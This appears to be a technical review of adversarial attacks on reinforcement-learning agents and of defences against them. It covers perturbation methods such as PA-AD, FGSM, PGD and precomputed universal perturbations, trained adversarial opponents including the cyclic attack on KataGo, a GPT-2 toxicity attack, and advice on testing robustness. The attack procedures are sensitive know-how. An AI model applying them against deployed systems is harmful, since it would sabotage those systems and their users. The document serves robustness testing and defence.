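Against a stochastic policy, a perturbation changes the probabilities of the policy's actions. The director chooses a direction in which to push them, specified by one number per action, and the actor pushes as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director produces the most damaging attacker possible against both deterministic and stochastic policies. The proof assumes that the actor solves its search problem exactly, but gradient methods can only approximate the solution.

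Determinism makes planning easier for an attacker, because they only have to pick from a short list of actions. An attacker who knows the seed gains the same advantage against a stochastic policy.

In practice, planning did much more damage at the same perturbation budget. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a DQN agent scored 15 under an action-difference attack with ε = 0.0002 and −10 under an attack on its preferred action. PA-AD reduced its score to −21. An attacker that learned the perturbations directly, without PA-AD's split, had made almost no progress after the same number of training steps, and the agent still scored 20.

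Direct learning works better than PA-AD when observations contain few inputs. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 inputs, it lowered the return from 7,117 to −660, whereas PA-AD lowered it to −356. Both attacks need practice runs in which the attacker perturbs the observations and sees what reward the agent gets, but only PA-AD also needs the policy's weights.

### Choosing the moment

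An attacker may alter only a few observations, either because it can't tamper with more or because it wants to avoid notice. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) attacked a Pong agent only when the agent's value estimate was above a threshold, which meant it was probably about to score. This attack altered about 120 frames per episode and was very effective, whereas altering every tenth frame affected about 125 and did much less harm. A low limit on the number of altered frames is therefore weak protection if the attacker can compute the agent's value estimate.

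Timing matters in another way for agents with memory, which carry an internal summary of the past from one step to the next. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such agents that use a world model, a learned simulator that lets an agent predict how its situation will develop. The results below are for one of these agents, Dreamer, on four simulated control tasks. The attack makes each new observation clash with the model's prediction. The score is the average over several budgets, as a share of the maximum.

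| Frames altered | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.585 |
| First half of the episode | 0.748 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.802 |
| Every second frame | 0.803 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.950 |
| All, with random noise instead of an attack | 0.911 |

Attacks in the first half did more harm than attacks in the second half, probably because the errors stayed in the agent's memory after the attack stopped. With three clean frames between attacks, the agent almost fully recovered.

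### One change for every observation

In the linear example, the weights are the same for every observation, so the best perturbation is too. Real networks aren't linear, but they are close enough that an attacker with a copy of the policy can prepare a single perturbation in advance. Kos and Song found a hint of this when their attack worked as well as before even though they computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it in between.

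In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) prepared the whole attack offline. They copied the agent's weights, recorded one episode and kept the observations where the choice of action seemed to matter most. They then built a single perturbation by going through these observations one by one. Whenever the perturbation failed to change the agent's action, they added the smallest extra change that would, then cut the result back to the allowed size. They stopped once the perturbation changed the action in 95% of the recorded observations, or after a set maximum number of passes.

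For a DQN agent in Pong, preparing the perturbation took about 36 seconds. Adding it to an observation then took about 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for computing a fresh FGSM attack. Both were fast enough to fit in the roughly 16 milliseconds between frames. But the agent's input included three earlier frames, which the FGSM attacker had to alter in the agent's memory. The prepared perturbation could be added to each frame as it arrived.

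At ε = 0.01, the prepared perturbation lowered the agent's score from 21 to −21 in Pong and from 34 to 2 in Freeway. It also worked on agents trained with PPO and A2C, two algorithms that produce stochastic policies. Only a PPO agent playing Freeway still did reasonably well at this budget. Tekgul and colleagues also tried a simpler version, which averages the gradients over part of the recording. It relies on Atari episodes being very similar, so they expect it might work less well in less predictable settings. For two simulated walking robots, the attacks needed budgets of about 0.2 to be effective, partly because they targeted the critic rather than the policy.

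An attacker needs the weights only to prepare this attack. Someone who had access to them for a few minutes could attack the agent months later, as long as the operator hadn't retrained it.

### What undefended agents lost

Huang and colleagues ran the first broad comparison in 2017. They trained agents with the same network architecture on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) using DQN, TRPO and A3C. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different initial weights, kept up to three of the best, and averaged each result over ten episodes.

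With FGSM and ε = 0.001, many agents lost half their score or more. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, this ε is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image. If software stores the image in 8 bits just before the network reads it, rounding removes the perturbation. Attacks this small show how fragile a network is, but to use one, an attacker may need to change the image inside the software, after it is rounded and before the network reads it.

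Huang and colleagues also let the attacker concentrate the same total change in a few pixels. With ε = 0.001 and 28,224 inputs, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. These changes are easier to see, but they did the most damage. In one Pong frame, the attack added a fake ball below the real one.

The attacks were weaker when the attacker lacked the initial weights and had to craft the attacks on another agent. But in most cases, attacks on a few pixels worked nearly as well when crafted on an agent trained with a different algorithm as they did with full access. Keeping the training seed and the initial weights secret made some attacks less effective but didn't stop them.

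Later attacks did more damage. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues attacked their undefended DQN agent with ten steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 1/255, a single brightness step. In Pong, the agent went from winning every point to losing every point, and its score fell from 21 to −21. The score fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

They also attacked PPO agents that controlled simulated robots. They rescaled the inputs to comparable ranges and set the attack budget to 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other robots.

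| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Training critic | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Robust Sarsa and action difference combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

The Hopper agent lost 8% of its return to random noise and 77% to the strongest attack tested. Sun and colleagues used a more damaging attack, PA-AD, with the same budget on a Hopper agent with the same unattacked return, and its return fell to 160.

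### How much of this is due to determinism

In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, the DQN agents were the only deterministic ones and the most susceptible, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. This doesn't establish that determinism made them susceptible, because DQN also differs from TRPO and A3C in other ways. It learns to predict returns, whereas the others adjust action probabilities directly, and it trains on stored experience from earlier versions of the policy. One action among thousands often makes little difference to the return, so a DQN's scores for different actions may be close together, which would make it easier to change which action scores highest.

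Later comparisons have the same weakness, and their results are mixed. Sun and colleagues attacked DQN and A2C agents in five Atari games. In four of them, the A2C agent kept more of its score even though its attacker had a larger budget. In Alien, for instance, it kept 31% at ε = 0.001, while the DQN agent kept 16% at ε = 0.00075. Zhang and colleagues attacked robots trained with PPO and with DDPG, which produces deterministic policies. At equal budgets, the DDPG agent lost slightly more of its return than the PPO agent on Hopper (82% against 77%) but much less on Walker2d (58% against 80%).

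The linear example suggests why sampling might help only when the policy's action probabilities are close. With a gap of 0.3, the softmax gives the first action a probability of 57%. A change of 0.0075 per input lowers this to 50%, and a change of 0.015 lowers it to 43%, whereas a deterministic policy would have switched completely. Multiplying all the scores by 20 doesn't change the deterministic policy's behavior, but the stochastic policy's probability of choosing the first action then starts at 99.8% and falls to 50% at 0.0075 and 0.2% at 0.015, so sampling hardly weakens the attack.

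Stochastic policies can collapse under attack. Wang treated PPO agents as stochastic and attacked them with a budget of 4 brightness levels out of 255. The agents' average score fell from 99 to −6 in Boxing and from 2,836 to 63 in Space Invaders, while random noise with the same budget made almost no difference. Sampling can also give the attacker something new to exploit. One ARB4WM attack raises the entropy of the policy's action distribution, which makes the agent act more erratically. This directly harms only agents that sample their actions.

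To isolate the effect of determinism, a tester would have to run one trained network both with and without sampling, keep the starting positions and budget the same, and design an attack for each version. Huang and colleagues did not make this comparison. Anyone assessing a stochastic policy can make it easily, since switching off the sampling usually means changing one setting. The result would apply to the network being assessed.

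### Benchmarks and attacks from 2026

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) built a software library for such tests and used it on six agents, covering 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. They trained the agents with DQN, PPO and SAC on a simulated moon landing and a simple motorway simulator. Without a defence, the moon lander trained with SAC kept 59% of its normal score under PGD, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.05. The motorway agents' scores hardly fell, so results on one task don't reliably predict results on another.

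ARB4WM covered 20 control tasks and 80 combinations of agent and task. An attack on the agent's value estimate was the most damaging in 32 of those combinations. An attack that made the policy more erratic came first in 28, and one that pushed the action distribution away from its usual shape came first in 12. Two attacks on the agent's internal memory and predictions shared the other 8. Relying on one kind of attack is therefore risky, because whichever one a tester chose, a different one would have done more harm in at least 60% of combinations.

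Its agents were also vulnerable to attacks crafted for one another. In a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, perturbations made for Dreamer-InfoNCE left the other three agents with about 24% of the maximum score, averaged over budgets. Perturbations made for Dreamer left the others with about 45%.

Fan and colleagues' attack on safety-trained controllers needs no access to the controller's weights. The attacker trains three models on recorded behaviour and practice runs. The first is a stand-in for the controller, and the second predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The third gives higher scores to behaviour that looks less like the recorded safe behaviour and more like the attacker's own clumsier attempts. During the attack, PGD uses gradients from these models alone to search for a perturbation that makes the stand-in choose an action whose predicted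 result has a high score.

Across five simulated tasks with three budgets each, this attack did more harm than random perturbations in 12 of 15 cases. The three exceptions were all at small or medium budgets. In 7 of the 12 cases, it also did more harm than attacks that used the controller's own critics. In CarRun, where a car must stay in a corridor and keep to a speed limit, the attack raised the number of unsafe steps in a 300-step episode from 0.1 to 257 at the largest budget.

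*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) considers a white-box attacker who can alter the observations of only some agents in a team. The other agents may compensate for the resulting mistakes, so the attacker first looks for the actions that, within limits, would do the most harm even after the others' best response, and then for perturbations that trigger those actions. The paper reports that this causes more safety violations than earlier attacks without lowering the team's reward. Zhu, Jiang and Kong also argue that shared safety rules make agents more predictable and so easier to target.

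### Signs that an attack is too weak

A poor attack makes the policy look safer than it is. For Walker2d in the table above, a tester who had tried only random noise, the training critic and the action-difference attack would have reported that the robot kept at least 97% of its return. Robust Sarsa, with the same budget, left it with 20%.

In those results, neither of the two gradient-based attacks did noticeably more harm than random noise. Such attacks should easily do more harm than noise unless the policy is very robust, so the result is a reason to suspect that the attacks were faulty before concluding that the policy is robust.

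A result is also suspicious if a longer search does less harm than a shorter one. In RoAd-RL, one step of FGSM reduced the DQN moon lander's score to 79% of normal, while ten steps of PGD reduced it only to 85%. Mohan and colleagues conclude that a single step is enough, but the step size could also explain the result. By default, each of the library's ten PGD steps is a tenth of the budget, so an input reaches the limit only if all ten steps go the same way. FGSM always uses the full budget. A PGD attack with larger steps, which Proj would keep within the limit, might well have done more harm than either.

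More access to the policy should not make an attack weaker either. In tests by Fan and colleagues on a physical robot, an attack guided by the controller's critic drove the robot off the track in only 3 of 10 runs, far less often than their attack without such access. The critic's estimate was nearly flat within the budget, and following its gradient mostly made the robot slow down. A tester who had used only the critic-guided attack would have concluded that even an attacker with inside knowledge posed little threat.

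Perfect scores also need an explanation. One motorway agent in RoAd-RL, trained with PPO, scored exactly 1.000 times its normal result under every attack and with every defence, including some defences that badly disrupted other agents by distorting their observations. Perhaps it takes the same actions whatever it observes, in which case no perturbation could affect it. A tester can check this by feeding it random observations. More generally, raising ε until the observations contain nothing useful should ruin the score of any policy that depends on them. If such a policy still scores well, the attack or the measurement is faulty.

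Scores can misrepresent an attack's effect. The PPO moon lander in RoAd-RL scored up to 47% above normal under attack, but Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The agent was poor to begin with, and the perturbations sometimes helped it by accident. In one of Fan and colleagues' drone tasks, raising the attack budget eventually lowered the number of unsafe steps per episode, even though the share of unsafe steps rose from 9% to 26%. The number fell because 94% of episodes now ended early, which left less time for violations to add up.

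Lengthening the search until the result stops changing is an easy precaution. Zhang and colleagues did this with their most robust Atari agents, increasing PGD from 10 steps to 50, and found no further loss. This rules out the possibility that the search was too short, but it may still have had the wrong objective. For some networks, one can prove that no perturbation within the budget can change a given action. Zhang and colleagues tried this on their undefended agents for Pong, Freeway and BankHeist, and could not prove it for any action.

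## Measuring exposure to a trained opponent

An adversarial policy can use only its own legal moves, and it may need hundreds of well-chosen ones to cause a single mistake. Testers measure exposure to such an opponent by training one against the policy being tested and recording how often it wins.

### Turning a game into a learning problem

The tester first freezes the policy, so that its weights no longer change. For the opponent, the agent is then just another part of the environment. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and the game moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a, b) if the opponent takes action b. The opponent faces a Markov decision process in which action b leads to s′ with probability

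Σ_a π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a, b).

The policy is frozen, so nothing in this formula changes while the opponent learns, and standard reinforcement learning works. In the matching game, for example, an opponent facing the coin that gives 1 nine times in ten needs only a few rounds to find that picking 1 usually wins. In self-play, where two agents train against each other, a winning strategy may start losing as the other agent adjusts.

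The tester can train the opponent without the agent's weights, as long as the two can play many games. If the agent has a memory, its next action depends partly on that memory, which the opponent can't normally see. A tester who has the weights can run a copy of the network and show the opponent the copy's memory.

The strongest possible opponent plays a best response, the strategy that does best against this one policy. Training rarely finds it, so a trained opponent's win rate gives only a lower bound on exploitability. In a game without draws where each player takes each side equally often, a perfect policy can guarantee a 50% win rate. If a trained opponent wins 97% of its games against the tested policy, that policy can guarantee at most 3%, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. If the opponent wins only 10%, the tester has learned very little, because a better opponent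 may exist.

### Replaying a win

If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, the same moves always get the same replies, so an opponent that wins once can win again by repeating its moves. A list of those moves is a complete attack, and anyone can use it without a network, access to the policy or skill at the game.

A tester can't assume that an opponent with a low win rate is harmless. If a deterministic agent always starts from the same position, an opponent that wins one game in 1,000 can record its moves from that game and repeat them to win every later game. The same method works against a stochastic policy if the program starts every game with the same seed.

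Random starting positions prevent an exact replay. Variation that few operators think about can also prevent one, such as when a search runs on several processor threads and its result depends on which thread finishes first. A tester can check for variation by playing the same recorded moves twice and noting where the agent's replies first differ. Accidental variation is poor protection because it may disappear when someone changes the hardware or a setting.

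### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents for four games between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The other games were a penalty shootout and two versions of sumo wrestling, one with human-shaped robots and one with four-legged ones. Another team had trained the policies they attacked, using self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each opponent for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, without access to the attacked policy's weights.

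In You Shall Not Pass, the trained blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, making movements that looked random, and the runner usually failed to get past. Blockers that actually moved at random, or did not move at all, won less than 1% of games.

In sumo, a wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the opponent learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One policy fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the opponent. Against two other policies, the opponent won 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did.

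To find out why the blocker won, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by replacing its observed position with a fixed, typical one. The runner then won 99% of games against it. Against an ordinary blocker, the same change raised the runner's loss rate from 47% to 78%. The trained blocker was therefore winning through what the runner saw, as the attackers in the previous section did, but it used legal moves rather than altering the input.

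The policies drew their actions at random, and three of the four games also started from random positions. The opponents therefore could not have been repeating a fixed sequence of actions, so determinism does not explain these results.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained a policy against the opponent that had beaten it. The retrained policy beat that opponent, but repeating the attack produced a new opponent that won. The new opponent physically interfered with the agent, so retraining seemed to have stopped the stranger attacks that worked without such interference. They suggested that several rounds of retraining might protect against a wider range of opponents, an idea later work on Go tested.

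### Letting the opponent see inside

In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) gave the opponent the target network's action probabilities, its estimate of the return and the activations of its last internal layer at each step. These activations summarise how the network represents the situation.

The test used a football simulator and 20 target policies. Opponents that saw the target's activations did as well after 5 million training steps as black-box opponents did after 50 million, and did better with further training. Opponents that saw only the target's action probabilities and estimated return also did better than the black-box ones, though by less.

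Both sides in this simulator move at the same time, so the action probabilities help the opponent predict the target's next move. They help more when the target is more deterministic. Casper and colleagues penalised randomness in the second half of the targets' training because this made the opponents behave more consistently. They didn't repeat the test with more random targets, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the targets' reduced randomness.

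The gain was smaller for GPT-2, an early language model, where the attacker changed the model's internal activations to make it produce toxic text. Attackers that could see the activations before changing them trained faster, but by the end both kinds of attacker did about equally well. Casper and colleagues also used the method as a defence in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, by training the robot's policy against an adversary that disturbed its actions. Policies trained against an adversary with inside information were not clearly more robust than those trained against one without it.

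An assessor usually has the policy's weights, so it makes sense to give a test opponent access to them. An outside attacker could use the weights during a real game only by also working out what the target observes at each step.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The best-studied case is Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

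KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Visits measure the search's length and are roughly the number of positions the search examines per move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, describe opponents trained to beat KataGo. The opponent could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, including the probability of every move, but it couldn't see the weights. Wang and colleagues call this grey-box access. When the opponent searched ahead, it drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's own network, so it could plan to exploit mistakes that a sensible player would not make. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it started winning, it faced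 stronger versions, and later ones that searched longer.

Wang and colleagues trained their first opponent with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead. They then patched KataGo so that it could not pass in such positions, and the opponent lost all 1,000 of its games. But a new opponent trained against the patched program found a more serious weakness.

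The new opponent begins by placing a small group of stones that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The opponent then slowly encircles the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move until move 189.

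David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the empty points next to a ring of stones more than once, which would make the ring look much safer than it is. Information passes through the network from stone to neighbouring stone, and it may travel around the ring without any sign that it has returned to where it started.

Wang and colleagues tested this opponent against KataGo at several search lengths:

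| KataGo's search | Passing patch | Games won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,007 of 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits | No | 973 of 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | No | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | No | 72% of 50 |

By one estimate, KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, so longer searches are not a practical defence. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

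The opponent plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. A tester can therefore conclude that it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by being a stronger player.

### Reuse by people and other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the opponent, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than theirs. If either program had been fully deterministic, repeating the opponent's moves from any one of its wins against that program would have won every time.

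People could reuse the attack much more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from game records and then played without help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on a public Go server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. Pelrine also won after giving that program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

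Keeping a policy's weights secret is weak protection if a similar policy is public, because an attacker can train against the public policy and look for a strategy that also works against the secret one.

### Defences that failed

In December 2022, Wu began adding the attack to KataGo's training by starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. By May 2023, the original opponent was winning only 118 of 2,000 games against the new network when that network played without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47% of games against the same network searching with 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

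Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own continued retraining. The second was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest opponent and the opponent then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

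| Network attacked | Opponent's wins at 4,096 visits | Opponent's wins at 65,536 visits | Opponent's training compute, relative to the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before retraining | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | – | 78% | 467% |

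The compute figures include the training of the earlier opponents from which training started. Wang and colleagues give the first figure as 14% because they used a lower estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The transformer's figure is high because that network was trained only briefly, while most of the opponent's training came from the original attack on KataGo. The opponent's additional training took about 409 days on one V100 graphics processor, compared with 563 for the transformer.

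Every opponent in the table won by capturing rings. After retraining, the networks could handle the rings they had seen, but they could still lose to a ring of a different size or with different stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human. Tseng and colleagues point out that an amateur could defeat all of the ring attacks the same way, by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

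Another attack, which didn't use rings, got the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where the rules against repetition stopped the network from recapturing. The opponent won 91% of games when the network searched with 512 visits, but did worse against longer searches.

After nine rounds of training, the final network usually beat all the opponents from earlier rounds, provided it searched for at least 16 visits. But the training also made it a weaker player, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games with both programs at 4,096 visits. A new opponent, trained without access to any of the intermediate networks, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits, after less than 5% as much training as the target. That opponent won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make attacks harder.

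The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that share its mistakes. They suggest training against a wider variety of attacks or maintaining a population of strategies.

In the January 2025 revision of the paper, they still concluded that none of the three defences could withstand a newly trained opponent. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so these win rates are weak evidence about a KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, which may have learned to handle the published attacks. Earlier networks also learned to beat old opponents and then lost to new ones, so a tester would need to train a new opponent before calling a recent network safe.

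### Determinism or a systematic error?

KataGo doesn't play deterministically by default. After its search, it chooses each move with a probability proportional to

(visits to that move)^(1/τ),

where τ is a setting called the temperature. According to *gtp_example.cfg*, the example configuration file that comes with KataGo, τ starts at 0.5 and falls towards 0.10 as the game goes on. Suppose the search gives one move 300 visits and another 150. Ignoring KataGo's other adjustments, it picks the second move 20% of the time when τ is 0.5, but only 0.1% of the time when τ is 0.10. So it varies its opening a good deal and later plays almost deterministically unless two moves are close.

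The program also rotates or reflects the board at random before showing it to the network, which can slightly change the output. By default, both the search and these transformations use randomly generated seeds, though the matches in the two studies may have used other settings. Wang and colleagues do describe KataGo's search as random, and note that its move may differ from the one their opponent predicted, even when the opponent simulated the full search.

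A memorised sequence of moves would soon fail against this much variation, so an opponent that won 1,048 games in a row must have been adapting to KataGo's replies. A human player also used the attack successfully, and it worked against programs with different weights. These results indicate a systematic error in how these networks evaluate rings.

Wang and colleagues found further evidence inside the network by comparing pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, enough to break the ring. Breaking the ring made little or no difference to the state of the game, but it sharply changed many KataGo networks' evaluations. The difference was clearest in a few groups of neurons in one layer, and retraining on ring positions changed the same groups.

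More randomness would probably not have protected KataGo. To avoid the trap by chance, it would have had to play moves it rated as worse, and do so often enough to matter in a game with many chances to go wrong. Wang and colleagues did not vary the randomness on its own, so its exact effect is unknown.

The attack required the policy to stay fixed long enough for an opponent to train against it. An opponent can still do this if the fixed policy is stochastic, as the robots' policies were. Changing the policy's weights hinders an attacker more. After Wang and colleagues adapted their opponent to the May 2023 network, the opponent's win rate against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits fell from 97% to 56%.

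Predicting KataGo's moves more accurately gave the opponent a small advantage. The opponent's search normally assumed that KataGo played without searching. In five games against KataGo at a million visits, this assumption led the opponent to lose a winning position. When Wang and colleagues let it simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the right move in all five, and in two of them 10 simulated visits were enough. An attacker who also knew the seed could in principle predict KataGo's replies exactly, but there was little left to gain because KataGo already lost 97% of the games.

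### Budget, fresh opponents and when to stop

An assessor who trains an opponent with too little compute can underestimate a policy's exposure, as the Go results show. An opponent trained with about 1% of KataGo's training compute could beat KataGo without search, but won almost no games against it at 4,096 visits. Its win rate at 4,096 visits rose to 65% when its training compute reached 4.7% of KataGo's, and to 94% at 7.6%. Most of the successful attacks on retrained versions of KataGo used between 5% and 13%. If a policy's failure would be serious, a tenth of its original training compute is a reasonable starting point for training an opponent. The robot opponents needed less than 3% of the original training steps, so simpler tasks may take less compute to test.

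The test should use the settings of the deployed system, including the length of any search. A test of KataGo without search would have exaggerated the danger from the passing trick, which stopped working once KataGo searched for 32 visits or more.

One training run is not enough, because some runs get stuck. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a weakness, five runs will all miss it 17% of the time, and ten runs will all miss it 3% of the time. Gleave and colleagues trained five opponents against each policy and kept the best. A tester who does this should play new games with the chosen opponent before reporting its win rate, since the best of five results is partly due to luck.

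The runs should also start from different opponents. Tseng and colleagues found the attack without rings by starting from an early opponent that had not yet learned to use them. When they started from later opponents, they got new versions of the ring attack. After any retraining, the assessor needs new opponents, because a policy's success against the old ones only confirms that the retraining worked.

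The assessor can set a threshold in advance, such as winning half the games at the deployed settings, and stop when an opponent reaches it. Stopping after a failure is harder to justify. In the nine-round experiment, the opponents from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the networks they had trained on, so those networks looked robust. The final opponent, which trained for longer, beat all of them. If an opponent stops improving, the assessor should therefore try another starting point before stopping.

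If the win rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the assessor should report the trend. A conference deadline forced Wang and colleagues to stop their attack on the May 2023 network. They roughly estimated that reaching a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits would have taken about 10,000 days on one V100 processor, compared with about 1,200 days to attack the original KataGo. Retraining had greatly increased the compute needed for the attack but had not prevented it.

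An opponent that wins none of 50 games could still have a true win rate of about 6%, and one that wins none of 1,000 could still have a rate of about 0.3%. Such rates may be acceptable for a policy that varies its play. For a deterministic policy in a repeatable environment, a single win is a failure, so the assessor should also count every win during the opponent's training and try to replay it.

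## Making a single policy harder to exploit

An operator can make a single network harder to exploit in three main ways. Robust training adjusts the weights so that small changes to an observation have less effect on the action. Action sampling makes the next action harder to predict. Input noise adds random values to each observation, which can disrupt a perturbation fitted closely to the network. Robust training still works when the attacker knows everything about the policy, but the other two work only if the attacker cannot predict the random draws.

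### Penalising changes in the action

Early attempts to make policies robust by attacking them during training lowered their performance even when they were not attacked. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a Hopper agent during half of its training steps, its return without an attack was 174, compared with 3,168 for an agent trained normally. In Pong, similar training lowered the score without an attack from 21 to 10, and the agent still lost every point when attacked.

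Their own method, from 2020, adds a penalty to the training objective and leaves the training episodes unchanged. For each state in the training data, the algorithm looks for the allowed observation that changes the policy's action the most, then adjusts the weights to make that change smaller. For policies with continuous actions, the penalty is based on the same distance that the maximal action difference attack tries to maximise.

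A DQN needs a different penalty because its action either changes or doesn't. Let a* be the action the network prefers at the true observation. For each state, the penalty is the larger of −c and

max over ŝ in B(s) of [highest score of any other action at ŝ − score of a* at ŝ],

where c is a small positive constant. If a* falls 0.2 behind a rival at the worst allowed observation, the penalty is 0.2, and training pushes the scores apart. Once a* leads by at least c at every allowed observation, the penalty stops falling and no longer affects that state.

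Finding the worst observation exactly is usually impractical. One alternative is a gradient search, which may miss it. The other is convex relaxation, which replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with simple upper and lower bounds and computes a limit on how far the outputs can move. Convex relaxation takes longer, but it can sometimes prove that no allowed perturbation changes an action.

The results below are for agents trained with the gradient search. The attack scores are the lowest that Zhang and colleagues obtained with the attacks described earlier.

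| Task | Undefended agent, under attack | Penalised agent, no attack | Penalised agent, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Pong | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 0 | 34 | 24 |
| BankHeist | 56 | 1,245 | 1,006 |

The penalty reduced returns little when there was no attack, and the defended Humanoid agent scored higher than the undefended one, which scored 5,271. Hopper's worst return under attack nearly doubled, but it was still 60% below the agent's return without an attack. Convex relaxation gave Hopper a slightly lower worst return of 1,224.

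This protection does not depend on keeping the policy secret, since the attackers in these tests had the weights and the Pong agent is deterministic. But the evidence for the Atari agents in the table comes only from failed attacks. Zhang and colleagues also tried to prove that no attack within the budget could change these agents' actions, but they could not prove it for any action.

The mathematical case for the penalty has improved since. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the constant in the 2020 limit on lost return was wrong. The corrected limit is

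2 × (largest absolute reward)/(1 − γ)² × (average distance).

This version still uses the largest total variation distance that the attacker can cause in each state, but averages it over the states the policy visits without an attacker. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant rises only from 19,802 to 20,000. Averaging has a larger effect. If the attacker can completely change the action in one visited state in a thousand and has no effect elsewhere, the loss is at most 20 out of a possible 100, whereas the original worst-state version would be uninformative.

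### Training against a learned attacker

A smoother network doesn't remove every weakness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed this with a small grid in which an agent must reach a target and avoid traps. The agent had no neural network, only a table with the best action for each cell. An attacker who could shift the agent's observed position by one cell repeatedly drove it into a trap. A policy with just eight internal memory states almost eliminated the effect, because it could use earlier observations to judge where it really was.

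Their method, alternating training, therefore aims to teach the agent how to act when its observations may be false. The algorithm freezes the agent and trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, as described earlier. It then freezes the attacker, trains the agent on the altered observations, and repeats both steps. The attacker improves along with the agent, unlike the fixed attack methods in the early attempts. Zhang and colleagues gave some agents a recurrent network, which can remember past observations.

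The table shows each agent's return without an attack, followed by its lowest return under six kinds of attack. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. The last two columns are for agents with memory.

| Robot | Undefended | 2020 penalty | Alternating training | Alternating training and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167; 636 | 3,705; 1,076 | 3,487; 1,224 | 3,291; 1,772 |
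| Walker2d | 4,472; 1,086 | 4,487; 2,908 | 3,920; 3,219 | 3,842; 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687; −872 | 4,292; 2,511 | 5,612; 716 | 5,359; 3,765 |
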